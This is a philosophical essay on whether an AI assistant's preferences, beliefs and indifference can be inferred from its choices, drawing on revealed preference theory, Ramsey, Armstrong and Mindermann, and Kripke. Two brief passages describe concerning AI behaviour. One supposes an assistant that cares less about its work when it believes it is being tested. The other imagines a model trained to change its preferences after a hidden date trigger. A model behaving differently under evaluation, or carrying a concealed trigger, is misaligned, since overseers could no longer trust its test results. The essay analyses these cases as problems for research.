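The claim about evidence is that economists should consider only choices. Its best-known defenders are Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. The blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes their main argument, which is that if a theory inspired by psychology or brain science predicts new choices, economists can test it on choices, and otherwise it adds nothing. They also point out that only a person's choices, and no physiological examination, can reveal how averse she is to risk.

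The dilemma is a good argument that a theory of choice should have consequences for choice, but it doesn't follow that only choices can be evidence for the theory. Two theories may fit every choice made so far but predict different choices in a situation nobody has yet faced, and a brain scan might help us decide between them before anyone faces it. Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that we want to know about preferences only to predict choices, but someone may want to know whether an AI system has desires that matter morally.

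The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection to the programme in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He pointed out that economists were confident in Samuelson's axioms even though they had checked very few actual choices against them. He thought this confidence came from how reasonable the axioms sound when we read them as claims about preferences in the ordinary sense, so the theory was relying on the ordinary notion of preference that it claimed to do without.

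The third claim is that a preference just is a pattern of choices. The best argument against it concerns belief. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking that it is avocado. If we infer her preferences from this choice, we will conclude that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, and we will predict her next meal badly. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and he thinks the problem is especially clear in games. A player's best move often depends on how she ranks outcomes that only her opponent can choose between. She never chooses between those outcomes, so her choices don't directly reveal that ranking.

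Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants that an economist must know what the agent believes about the options, but she includes those beliefs in the description of the options and still treats preferences as patterns of choice. On this account, Sam chose "what she took to be avocado". Beck quotes Thoma's two conditions for describing options. The description should be consistent with what the agent believes about them, and it should include any feature the agent perceives that would affect the choice. In one of Thoma's examples, an agent drinks coffee one day and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. The description has to include the meeting because it affects what she drinks.

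Beck argues that, when describing the options, we should include exactly the features that make a difference because the agent's preferences respond to them. On his view, Thoma is therefore using information about the agent's motives without calling it that. He seems right that both sides would include the same features. But Thoma could discover which ones matter by adding or removing a meeting and watching what the agent drinks, without saying what in the agent responds to meetings. A more serious problem for applying her view to AI systems is that she needs to know the agent's beliefs before she can describe the options. Ramsey could get beliefs from choices only by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. Anyone who wants to avoid that assumption needs another way to find out what a model believes.

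Another argument against Thoma's side is that a pattern of choices can't cause the choices that make it up. So if preferring falafel is just choosing it, "she chose the falafel because she prefers it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that explanations needn't cite causes or constraints. On the unificationist view she recommends, we can explain a choice by showing that it fits a pattern that covers many other choices.

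Mentalists want more than this, and Dietrich and List think they can get it by treating preferences as functional states, without studying brains. Beck uses the coffee drinker to show that a mentalist's claim about the process behind someone's choices can be false even if it fits every choice observed. Suppose we observe her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea summarizes those choices perfectly, but it misdescribes the process that produced them, because the same process would have led her to choose tea before a meeting.

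A behaviourist can answer that she was talking about hypothetical choices all along, including those on days with meetings, which brings the two sides close together. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to produce certain outputs from certain inputs, and that there is no sharp line between mentalist and behavioural answers. In the later *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) also allows that the best explanations will often cite mental states. But she expects these states to be partial evaluations of particular aspects of an option, such as the taste of coffee, rather than the complete rankings of finely described options that decision theory attributes to people.

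The disagreement still matters when an agent has no strict preference. If being indifferent and having no ranking would lead to the same choices in all circumstances, a strict behaviourist must conclude that they are the same. A mentalist can think that they differ even though choices don't show the difference.

### Three tests for indifference

Suppose we tell the assistant that it must either translate a page or proofread a letter, and it translates the page. It may prefer translation, but it may also be indifferent, or have no ranking of the two, and have translated only because it had to choose. One choice is therefore never enough to show indifference. Sen discussed the old story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks. If the ass had been indifferent, either haystack would have done, so its trouble was that it couldn't rank them. If it had eaten from one, an economist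 who equates choice with preference would have concluded that it thought that haystack at least as good as the other.

We could repeat the offer many times and count the assistant as indifferent if it picks each task about half the time. Suppose it translates in 52 of 100 trials. With a sample of this size, its true rate could easily be between 42 and 62 per cent. On the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the gap in utility between translation and proofreading could then be between −0.32 and 0.49. More trials would narrow the range, but they would never show that the gap is exactly zero.

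More trials also don't help if something other than indifference makes the picks come out even. A model that always takes the first option will split 50/50 once the researcher randomises the order. She can catch this by looking at each order separately. It is harder to catch a model that writes out its reasoning and firmly favours translation in half the trials and proofreading in the other half. Greedy decoding can produce the same pick in every trial, however close the scores are. To infer indifference from an even split, we have to assume that a single ranking underlies all the trials and that picks become more even as the options get closer in value.

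Alternatively, we could assign the assistant one task and offer to swap it for the other. If it would pay a small price to swap translation for proofreading, it presumably prefers proofreading. If it won't pay to swap in either direction, it has no strict preference, provided that even a slight preference would be worth the price. But an agent that has no ranking of the tasks, or that simply sticks with whatever it has, might also refuse to pay in both directions. Free swaps are no better, since an indifferent agent can accept or refuse them. We therefore have to assume that the agent isn't attached to what it already has, and even then the swap test doesn't distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking.

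Philosophers use the small improvement test to check whether an assistant is indifferent between two options. They add a slight bonus to one option and see whether that settles the choice. If the assistant is indifferent between translation and proofreading, and prefers translation with a glossary to translation without one, it should also prefer translation with a glossary to proofreading. If it doesn't, it wasn't indifferent between translation and proofreading.

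Suppose two assistants score tasks from 0 to 10 for interest and usefulness. Both give translation 8 for interest and 4 for usefulness, and proofreading 5 and 7. A glossary adds half a point to the usefulness of translation. The first assistant adds up the scores, so it values both tasks at 12 and is indifferent. With the glossary, translation is worth 12.5 and it prefers translation. The second assistant can't trade interest against usefulness. It prefers one task to another only if the task is at least as good in both respects and better in one. It prefers translation with the glossary to translation without, but it can't rank either of them against proofreading. The glossary would have to add 3 points of usefulness before this assistant preferred translation to proofreading.

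In practice the picks are noisy. On the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the first assistant would pick translation with the glossary over proofreading about 62 per cent of the time. If the second assistant picks at random when it has no ranking, it would pick translation with the glossary 50 per cent of the time. A researcher would need about 130 trials to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level.

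Even a clear result could be misleading. Suppose a model firmly prefers translation in half its trials and proofreading in the other half, with a utility gap of 3 each time. A bonus of 0.5 for translation raises how often it picks translation only from 50 to 52 per cent, so it would look much like an agent with no ranking, although it has one in every trial. An agent may also notice the value of a glossary when it compares two translation tasks that are otherwise identical, but miss it when it compares translation with proofreading. It would then fail to respond to the bonus even if it valued the two original tasks equally. The small improvement test therefore assumes that the agent keeps the same ranking across trials and is as sensitive to the bonus when comparing different kinds of task as when comparing two versions of the same task.

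It also assumes that the agent doesn't settle unranked pairs consistently. Suppose the second assistant always takes proofreading when it has no ranking between proofreading and another option. It will choose proofreading over translation with or without the glossary, and translation with the glossary over translation without. These choices match those of an agent that ranks proofreading first, translation with the glossary second and plain translation last.

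### Equal, unranked or on a par

In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok (2006) work out when choices can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. They let the agent accept more than one option, as in the formal description of choice given earlier. The standard theory requires the agent's choices to fit a complete ranking. Eliaz and Ok require only that, whenever the agent rejects an option, it accepts at least one other option whose presence always leads it to reject the first. An agent with gaps in its ranking can meet this condition.

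The second assistant, for example, accepts both options when offered translation or proofreading, and both when offered translation with the glossary or proofreading. But it accepts only the glossary version when offered translation with or without the glossary. No complete and consistent ranking fits all three choices. On Eliaz and Ok's approach, an agent that accepts both of two options is indifferent between them if it treats them alike in comparison with every other option. If it treats them differently in comparison with some third option, as the assistant does here with the glossary version, it has no ranking of them.

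This defines the distinction in terms of choices, which a behaviourist should welcome. But it requires us to know every option that the agent finds acceptable, and an experiment records only the one it took. With a language model, a researcher could count an option as acceptable if its letter gets a high enough probability, but would then have to choose the threshold. A task that the model picks 45 per cent of the time would be acceptable under a threshold of 40 per cent but not under one of 50 per cent.

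Eric Danan (2008), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, starts from the single picks that we observe. An agent may be indifferent between two options and yet always take the same one. Savage had suggested adding a little money to the options to expose this, and Danan turned the suggestion into a theorem. If the agent always takes an option it strictly prefers, if every option has slightly better ones close to it, and if tiny changes in the options never reverse a strict preference, then we can recover the agent's preferences from its picks. An indifferent agent switches when the neglected option gets even the slightest bonus, while an agent with a strict preference switches only if the bonus is large enough to outweigh that preference. This lets us separate indifference from strict preference, but it doesn't help with the assistant that always takes proofreading when it has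 no ranking, because that assistant also needs a large bonus to switch.

Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer tried a different approach in *Are preferences complete?* (2006). They let people pay a small amount to postpone a choice between options. Someone who is indifferent gains nothing by waiting and so shouldn't pay, but someone who hasn't managed to rank the options might. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. That conclusion assumes that people had no other reason to pay, such as expecting to learn something new or liking to keep their options open. It's also unclear what paying to postpone would show about a language model that can't remember one conversation in the next, since the postponed choice may fall to a fresh run that hasn't thought about the matter.

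According to the philosopher Ruth Chang, two options can also be "on a par", meaning comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Neither seems better, and a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly beat Michelangelo, so they aren't equal. Chang then imagines a very bad sculptor, plainly worse than Mozart, who improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She doubts that any one of these steps could make him impossible to compare with Mozart. If she is right, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Critics reply that many small steps can add up to a large difference, as when a man loses his hair one strand at a time.

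Chang's argument concerns what is better than what, but the same question arises for an agent's preferences. The small improvement test can show that an agent isn't indifferent between two options. If parity exists, though, the test can't detect it, because an agent that regards the options as on a par will respond to a slight bonus in the same way as an agent that can't compare them. Before we could use choices to distinguish these two agents, we would have to say what the one with parity does differently.

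### Piper's objection to Ramsey's axioms

All these tests assume that we can redescribe an option, or put it into a new offer, without changing how much the agent wants it. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, argues that Ramsey had no right to assume this. Indifference is intensional, meaning that it depends on how the agent thinks of the options. Someone may want to meet a novel's author and have no wish to meet her neighbour, although they are the same person. Ramsey starts with an agent's indifference between two offers, but his second axiom calls the offers "equivalent", which Piper takes to mean that one holds if and only if the other does. Logical equivalence lets us substitute one expression for another freely, but it has nothing to do with how much anyone values anything. Ramsey's axioms therefore use what she calls a "sub-logical" notion of consistency,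 which doesn't distinguish indifference from logical equivalence.

She is right that we could learn nothing about differences in value from a logical equivalence between two offers. Ramsey used the axiom to compare such differences, so he probably didn't mean logical equivalence. Bradley reads "equivalent" as "indifferent", and the axiom then makes sense as the requirement that one fair coin is as good as another. A particular agent may not satisfy this requirement, since it is not a matter of logic.

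Piper gives an example in which Ramsey's axiom seems to fail. She might strictly prefer peaches to pears when there is a 50 per cent chance that a coin will land heads, but be indifferent between them when there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, because worrying about the weather ruins her appetite. Since the uncertainty ruins her appetite, rather than the rain itself, the example may still count against the axiom even though the axiom applies only to ethically neutral propositions. One could object that rain isn't neutral for her if it changes how much she wants fruit, but she might enjoy peaches just as much in the rain as in the dry, once she knew which to expect. Rain could then pass Bradley's test for neutrality, which compares those two outcomes, and still spoil the measurement.

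We could fix this by describing the prize as "peaches, eaten while worrying about the weather". The coin and the rain would then offer different prizes, so the example would no longer count against the axiom. However, we would have to know what she worries about to describe her options, much as Thoma has to know what Sam believes. Piper's example also resembles Jeffrey's objection, since in both cases the experimenter changes what he wants to measure by mentioning a particular subject.

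Piper's other example in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* is about transitivity. She says she could be indifferent between cherries and apples, and between apples and peaches, yet strongly prefer peaches to cherries. She adds that this could happen even if she were judging them by flavour alone, and that it is hard to see anything irrational in it.

Whether this is a counterexample depends on a distinction she draws in the second volume. If being indifferent between two fruits means finding each at least as good as the other, and "at least as good as" is transitive, then indifference is transitive too. Cherries are at least as good as apples, which are at least as good as peaches, so cherries are at least as good as peaches, and she can't strictly prefer peaches. But if being indifferent only means having no strict preference either way, it includes cases where she doesn't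 rank the two fruits at all. Her choices then have the same form as the second assistant's, with apples in place of proofreading, and they are coherent.

Another explanation fits her remark about flavour better. Suppose she rates the flavour of cherries at 5, apples at 5.8 and peaches at 6.6, and can't notice a difference smaller than 1. She will notice no difference between cherries and apples, or between apples and peaches, but she will notice that peaches taste better than cherries. The only difficulty is that her preference for peaches is supposed to be strong, and on this explanation the gap between peaches and cherries must be smaller than two barely noticeable differences.

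So Piper may well be right that people who choose like this are not irrational. But Ramsey's axioms can still serve as conditions for measurement, and Bradley defends them that way. Piper's choices fail those conditions because the number for apples would have to equal both the number for cherries and the number for peaches. Ramsey's method therefore can't assign her a utility for apples, and the experimenter can discover this by testing all three pairs.

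Her point about descriptions is harder to answer, especially for a language model, which receives options only as text. To add a glossary to the translation task, the researcher has to add words to the prompt, and those words might change the model's choice even if the glossary itself made no difference. The researcher could check for this by adding an equally long sentence that offers nothing of value. If that sentence changes the choice as much as the glossary does, the result of the small improvement test reflects the wording and is not evidence about indifference.

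## Different preferences that fit the same choices

Suppose a researcher overcomes these difficulties and knows exactly how an assistant ranks every offer she can make. She still has to separate what it believes from what it wants, and its goals from its mistakes. She also has to decide what its choices tell her about offers she hasn't made. At each step, very different preferences can fit the same choices.

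### What the assistant believes and what it wants

The assistant from Ramsey's four steps values the poem at 1, translation at 0.25 and the spreadsheet at 0, and has a credence in rain of 0.25. For any two tasks X and Y, it values "X if it rains, Y if not" at

0.25 × u(X) + 0.75 × u(Y).

Now imagine another assistant, which thinks rain is as likely as not but cares less about everything when it rains. Each task is worth half its ordinary utility in the rain and one and a half times its ordinary utility in the dry. This assistant values the same offer at

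0.5 × 0.5 × u(X) + 0.5 × 1.5 × u(Y) = 0.25 × u(X) + 0.75 × u(Y).

The two assistants agree on the value of every such offer, including offers that guarantee one task whatever the weather, so they always make the same choices.

Utilities like the rival assistant's are called "state-dependent" because the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane discussed the problem they cause in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a general method for building rivals. We replace the agent's credences c with any other credences c′ that are above zero wherever c is, then multiply the utility of each outcome in each state s by c(s)/c′(s), so that the two changes cancel out. For example, an assistant with a credence of 0.9 in rain would also fit the same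 choices if tasks had about 0.28 times their ordinary utility in the rain and 7.5 times in the dry.

Giving the assistants evidence and watching how their choices change would not tell them apart. Suppose they see a forecast that is twice as likely to appear before rain as before dry weather. The original assistant's credence in rain rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and the rival's rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The original now weights rainy and dry outcomes by 0.4 and 0.6, while the rival weights them by 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3 and 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/2. Both pairs of weights are in the ratio 2 to 3, so the assistants still agree on every choice.

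The rival looks less contrived if we replace "it will rain" with "this conversation is a test". One assistant thinks there is a one in four chance that researchers are testing it, and cares equally about its work whether or not they are. Another thinks the chance is one in two, but cares only a third as much about what happens in a test. Neither seems strange, and a researcher who relied on her test results would want to know which one she had.

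Ramsey's method may seem to rule the rival out, since he was careful about which propositions are neutral. The original assistant finds a poem in the rain as good as a poem in the dry. The rival values them at 0.5 and 1.5, so rain isn't neutral for it. Ramsey's footnote tells the experimenter to use the utility of writing a poem in the rain when she calculates a credence. If she does this for the rival, she gets

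(0.25 − 0) / (0.5 − 0) = 0.5,

which is correct.

But she can't infer the utility of a poem in the rain from the assistant's choices. She would have to offer it a choice between a rainy world in which it writes a poem and a dry world in which it does some task, and she doesn't control the weather. She can offer a task in whatever weather comes, or let the task depend on the weather, but the assistant's choice between such offers doesn't change the chance of rain.

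For the same reason, we can't even tell from these choices whether the assistant likes rain. Adding the same amount to the value of every rainy outcome raises the value of every offer equally, so no choice changes. Suppose we add 1 to each rainy outcome for the rival. A poem is now worth 1.5 to the rival in either kind of weather, so an experimenter who could compare rainy and dry worlds, but checked only poems, would think the rival was indifferent to rain. But the spreadsheet is now worth 1 to it in the rain and 0 in the dry.

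We could tell the assistants apart by asking them, as Bradley suggests, which possibilities they would prefer to be true, but only if their answers expressed judgements about their own rankings.

Savage's theory doesn't solve the problem either. His theorem gives an agent a unique set of credences only if we describe the agent using utilities that stay the same in every state. The rival assistant makes exactly the choices that Savage's axioms require, so satisfying them doesn't show that an agent's utilities stay the same.

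### Whether different numbers mean different beliefs

The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that an agent whose preferences fit expected utility theory can also be described as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, as long as we change the rule that connects beliefs with choices.

In his example, we replace each credence c with

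b = 9c + 1,

so that b is 1 for something the agent is certain is false and 10 for something it is certain is true. The assistant's degree of belief in rain becomes 3.25 and its degree of belief in no rain becomes 7.75. These add up to 11, although its degree of belief that it will either rain or not is 10. Instead of multiplying each utility by a credence and adding up the results, we now multiply each utility by b, subtract the utility itself, and then add up. Since b − 1 = 9c, the total is always nine times the expected utility, and the ranking stays the same. The offer of a poem if it rains and a spreadsheet if not is worth

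(3.25 × 1 − 1) + (7.75 × 0 − 0) = 2.25.

Translation, which the assistant is certain to get if it chooses it, is worth 10 × 0.25 − 0.25, which is also 2.25.

One can reply that the standard description is simpler and explains the choices better. In it, the agent gives more weight to outcomes it thinks more likely, whereas Zynda's version adds 1 to every degree of belief and then subtracts something to undo the addition. This is a good reason to use the standard description. But the reply assumes that the two descriptions are competing accounts of the agent, when they may be the same account in different notation.

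*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues for this by comparison with length. We usually assign numbers to lengths so that they add up when we lay objects end to end. We could instead use 10 to the power of the length in metres. Rods of two and three metres would then measure 100 and 1,000, and the combined rod would measure 100,000, their product. The rods would be the same, but we would have to rewrite any law of physics that mentions length. Similarly, we can write beliefs on Zynda's scale if we rewrite the rule for choosing.

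But some rivals differ by more than notation. On the paper's account, two descriptions are equivalent if a fixed rule converts the credences of one into those of the other, another fixed rule does the same for the utilities, and the converted theory permits the same preferences. Zynda's description meets these conditions, but the state-dependent rival does not. The poem's single utility of 1 has to become 0.5 in the rain and 1.5 in the dry, and no rule that takes only the number 1 as input can give both. So the two assistants who disagree about rain have different psychologies even though they always make the same choices.

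The paper also discusses agents that distort their credences before acting on them. Suppose an assistant's degree of belief in rain is 0.5 and in no rain about 0.87, the square roots of 0.25 and 0.75. To value an offer with two possible prizes, it squares its degree of belief that it will get the better prize, multiplies the result by the difference in value between the prizes, and adds the value of the worse one. It therefore values "poem if it rains, spreadsheet if not" at 0.5² × 1, or 0.25, and its other choices also match those of the original assistant. Decision theorists would normally say that this agent has an attitude to risk that the original lacks. But we could also say that the degree of belief and the squaring together make up a credence of 0.25 in the simpler theory's sense.

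How much this matters depends on what credences are. Realists think they are psychological quantities that help cause preferences. They can say there is a fact about how likely the assistant thinks rain is, even though its choices don't reveal it. Constructivists think preferences are basic and credences are just a way of describing them, so for them all the descriptions in this part of the argument amount to the same thing. This removes the problem, but it also means there is no fact about whether an assistant thinks a test is likely or merely cares less about tests. That seems hard to accept, since the two would call for different remedies. One could give the first assistant better evidence about whether it was in a test, but the second would still care less about tests.

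### What it is trying to do and where it goes wrong

All these assistants choose in line with their beliefs and desires. An assistant that makes mistakes raises a further problem, which researchers have studied in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the agent tries to maximise the total over time.

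Even if the agent never makes mistakes, its behaviour in one environment may fit more than one reward. Suppose an assistant drafts letters and then sends them. It may get a reward of 1 for sending a letter and nothing for drafting it, or 0.5 for each. As long as it can always send what it drafts, it will behave the same way in both cases. But if the mail server is down, an assistant rewarded for drafting will still write the letter, while one rewarded only for sending has no reason to.

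*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh on how much an observer can learn about an agent's rewards by varying its environment. If she sees how a perfectly rational agent behaves under every possible set of rules for what actions lead to, she can work out its rewards except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Ramsey's utilities. She needs to exclude a reward of zero for everything, which would make any behaviour optimal because no action would be better than any other. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used a method that favours the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, so a zero reward has no advantage.

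Agents that make mistakes are much harder to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and oversights. They prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns the reward into that behaviour. The proof is short because we can choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

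Suppose an assistant translates letters well but always leaves out the postscript. Several explanations fit this behaviour. The most natural is that the assistant is trying to translate the whole letter and overlooks postscripts. But it could also be following a fixed habit without any aims. It could be perfectly maximising a reward that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation, including leaving out postscripts, and 0 to anything else. It could equally be perfectly minimising the negative of that reward. Or it could want to leave letters untranslated but be so bad at getting what it wants that it succeeds only with postscripts.

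These interpretations predict the same behavior in every environment, so testing the assistant in new ones can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. The problem therefore remains even if "choices" means everything the agent would do, not just what it has done.

If the assistant's aims changed, it would carry on as before if it were following a fixed habit, but would act differently if it were a maximiser. To test which interpretation is right, we would have to change its aims without changing its planning, and we couldn't know we had done that unless we could already tell its aims and its planning apart.

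The choice of interpretation matters to anyone who wants to help the agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents that act without knowing the right reward function. Whatever such an agent does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall possible on any reward function. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, so an observer who guesses wrong could fall that far short.

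### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to generate it, because we can just run the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But once we have a program for the behaviour, we need only a few more lines to describe it as a fixed habit. If K is the complexity of a pair, then

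K(habit, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for any planner p and reward R that fit, where c is a small constant. The same is true of the perfect maximiser and the perfect minimiser. All three are therefore about as simple as any interpretation can be. The reversed reading, on which the assistant wants to leave letters untranslated, is about as simple as the natural one, since it differs from it only by a couple of minus signs.

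A program's length depends on the programming language, and a language could use a single symbol for the natural reading. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that steps like reversing a sign take only a short program. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't help, since the habit takes hardly longer to run than the behaviour itself. If we count only the reward's complexity, the habit is simplest because its reward is zero everywhere. If we count only the planner's complexity, the maximiser scores very well. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex still lets us treat the agent as following a habit in half of all situations and as a maximiser in the rest.

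They conjecture, but don't prove, that the natural reading is more complex than these rivals. A full account of a person's aims and mistakes would need a lot of detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to specify the size of each such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked subjects which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle in decision theory. The subjects gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is true, preferring simpler explanations leads us away from the natural reading. Even if it is false, we still can't use simplicity to choose between the natural reading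 and its reversal.

To infer an agent's preferences from its choices, we need to assume something about how it plans. Many researchers use the Boltzmann model, which assumes that mistakes are random and big ones are rare. This works badly when an agent keeps making the same mistake. Suppose an assistant wants to finish quickly but always underestimates how long a poem will take, so it chooses the poem over the spreadsheet 90 per cent of the time. With the rationality parameter β set to 1, the model implies that the poem's utility is about 2.2 higher than the spreadsheet's. Further observations would make the researcher more confident of this mistaken conclusion. Owain Evans and colleagues instead allowed for particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. They inferred the biases and the preferences together, which works only if the researcher has thought of the right biases.

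Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", because they help to determine what counts as behaving reasonably. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as though his is even stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. We could normally find out by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But they point out that when we interpret other people in this way, we are already assuming a great deal about them. (They also suggest that the details of her reasoning could help, if we knew what they meant.)

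It is unclear which of these assumptions carry over to AI systems. When we think a person left out a postscript by oversight, we rely on long experience of people getting tired and missing things at the bottom of a page. An assistant that leaves out postscripts may have learned this from thousands of translated letters that had none, and it isn't obvious whether it is careless or has a different aim.

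### Offers that nobody has made

A record of choices is always finite, so it fits many different claims about what the system prefers in situations the record doesn't cover. The American philosopher Saul Kripke found a related but more radical argument in Wittgenstein's later work on following rules, and presented it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. (There is always some number too large for a person to have met before.) She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are less than 57, and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should answer 5 to keep using the word as she did before. As Jackman (2024) explains in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, the sceptic doesn't deny that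 she means plus now. But if nothing made it true that she meant plus in the past, nothing can make it true that she means plus now.

The sceptic also grants that she remembers everything she has ever done and knows every relevant fact about her own mind. The challenge is to say which of these facts made it true that she meant plus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the argument applies to desires as well as words. Just as the rule for addition makes some answers correct and others incorrect, a desire to smoke a particular cigar is satisfied only by smoking that cigar. If there is no fact about which rule someone is following, there may be no fact about what she wants.

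We can construct a similar case for preferences. In the opening example, a model usually preferred writing metaphors to alphabetizing forty words. Let U be a utility function that always ranks the metaphors above alphabetizing. Let U* agree with U when the list has up to forty words, and rank alphabetizing higher when the list is longer. Both functions fit the hundred picks equally well. The researcher could rule out U* by offering a list of 41 words, but she would then have to consider a function that differs from U starting at fifty words. Some such functions are plausible. An engineer could train a model to prefer metaphors until a certain date and alphabetizing afterwards, and nobody could discover this from choices it made under earlier dates.

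One reply is that U describes a more natural preference than U*. The philosopher David Lewis thought that some properties mark real similarities between things and others don't. Being green is more natural in this sense than being "grue", which means being green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Lewis also thought that natural properties are better candidates for what our words and thoughts are about. Kripke rejects a version of this reply that appeals only to the simplicity of addition. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is a fact here. Lewis's view supplies one, because it makes naturalness part of what determines the content of a thought.

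Simplicity at least counts against U* here, since a program for U* needs an extra instruction to change the ranking at forty words. Simplicity is therefore a better guide to untested offers than to the difference between aims and mistakes. But a language model may not respond to the features that seem natural to us. Wanting "the option that comes first" seems odd to us, but it may be one of the simpler patterns in a model's behaviour.

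Kripke's own solution accepts that there is no such fact as the sceptic demands, and explains talk of meaning by agreement within a community. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can judge that someone means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. This account is hard to extend to preferences because we don't expect people to share our tastes. Someone who would rather alphabetize words than write metaphors hasn't made a mistake by the community's standards, unlike someone who thinks that 68 + 57 is 5.

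### Dispositions and mistakes

The most obvious answer to the sceptic appeals to dispositions. If the woman would have answered 125 had anyone asked her earlier, then she meant plus. Similarly, if the model would still choose metaphors over a list of fifty words, its preferences don't change when the list reaches forty. A researcher can't observe every choice the model would make, but there are facts about what it would choose, and she can learn more of them by running more tests.

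Kripke replies that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Similarly, a language model has no disposition to choose between tasks whose descriptions are too long for it to take in at once.

Defenders of dispositions sometimes appeal to what a person would do with unlimited time and memory. Kripke objects that we have no idea what someone with a vastly larger brain would do. If we stipulate that she would go on adding as she intended to, we are assuming that she meant addition. His critics answer that scientists rely on idealisations all the time. They use laws about gases whose molecules take up no space, without knowing everything that would happen if such a gas existed.

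We may not need to settle this for preferences. Addition covers infinitely many numbers, but an assistant can prefer poems to spreadsheets without having any preference between tasks it could never read about. Accepting this answer does mean giving up the exact numbers that Ramsey's theorem provides, since they depend on his axiom about midpoints.

Kripke also objects that a disposition is about what someone will do, whereas what she means by "plus" bears on what she ought to answer. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning has this normative role. Some accept that 125 is the correct answer but deny that this alone obliges her to give it. The objection seems weaker for preferences, since a model that prefers metaphors isn't obliged to write them. Still, people can choose against their preferences by mistake, as when someone reaches for the tea and picks up the coffee. This is hard to explain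 if a preference is only a disposition to choose.

His objection from error is more serious. Some people are disposed to forget to carry when they add long columns of figures. If by "plus" they mean whatever function they are disposed to compute, then they mean a strange function on which their slips are correct, and they never make a mistake. We want to say that they mean addition and sometimes get it wrong. To say that, we have to set aside the dispositions that are mistakes, which we can't identify without already knowing that they mean addition. Appealing to what they would do under ideal conditions doesn't help, because conditions are ideal only if they exclude mistakes.

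This has the same form as the problem about planners and rewards. What a person means by "plus" corresponds to the reward, and how she works out the answer corresponds to the planner. "She means addition but forgets to carry" is like the natural reading of the assistant that leaves out postscripts. "She means the strange function and computes it perfectly" is like treating that assistant as a perfect maximiser. Everything the person would do fits both readings of her, and the same is true of the assistant.

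Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which reading is right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude only that an observer needs assumptions she can't get from behaviour, and compare this to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Their theorem supports only the weaker conclusion, because it shows that behaviour and simplicity don't single out an agent's aims but leaves open whether something else about the agent does.

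Kripke argues that the problem is no easier for machines, even for an adding machine, which seems to have the rule for addition built into it. A machine is finite, and its parts can break. If a gear slips and the machine gives a wrong answer, we call this a malfunction because the designer wanted the machine to add. A designer with other purposes might have wanted the gear to slip at exactly that point. So the machine's operations don't determine which of them are errors, and we have to appeal to the designer's intentions.

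Those intentions help even less with a language model. Developers may train a model to be helpful without any view on whether it should prefer metaphors to alphabetizing. And if their intentions did determine which of the model's choices were mistakes, its preferences would depend partly on those intentions and not on its choices alone.

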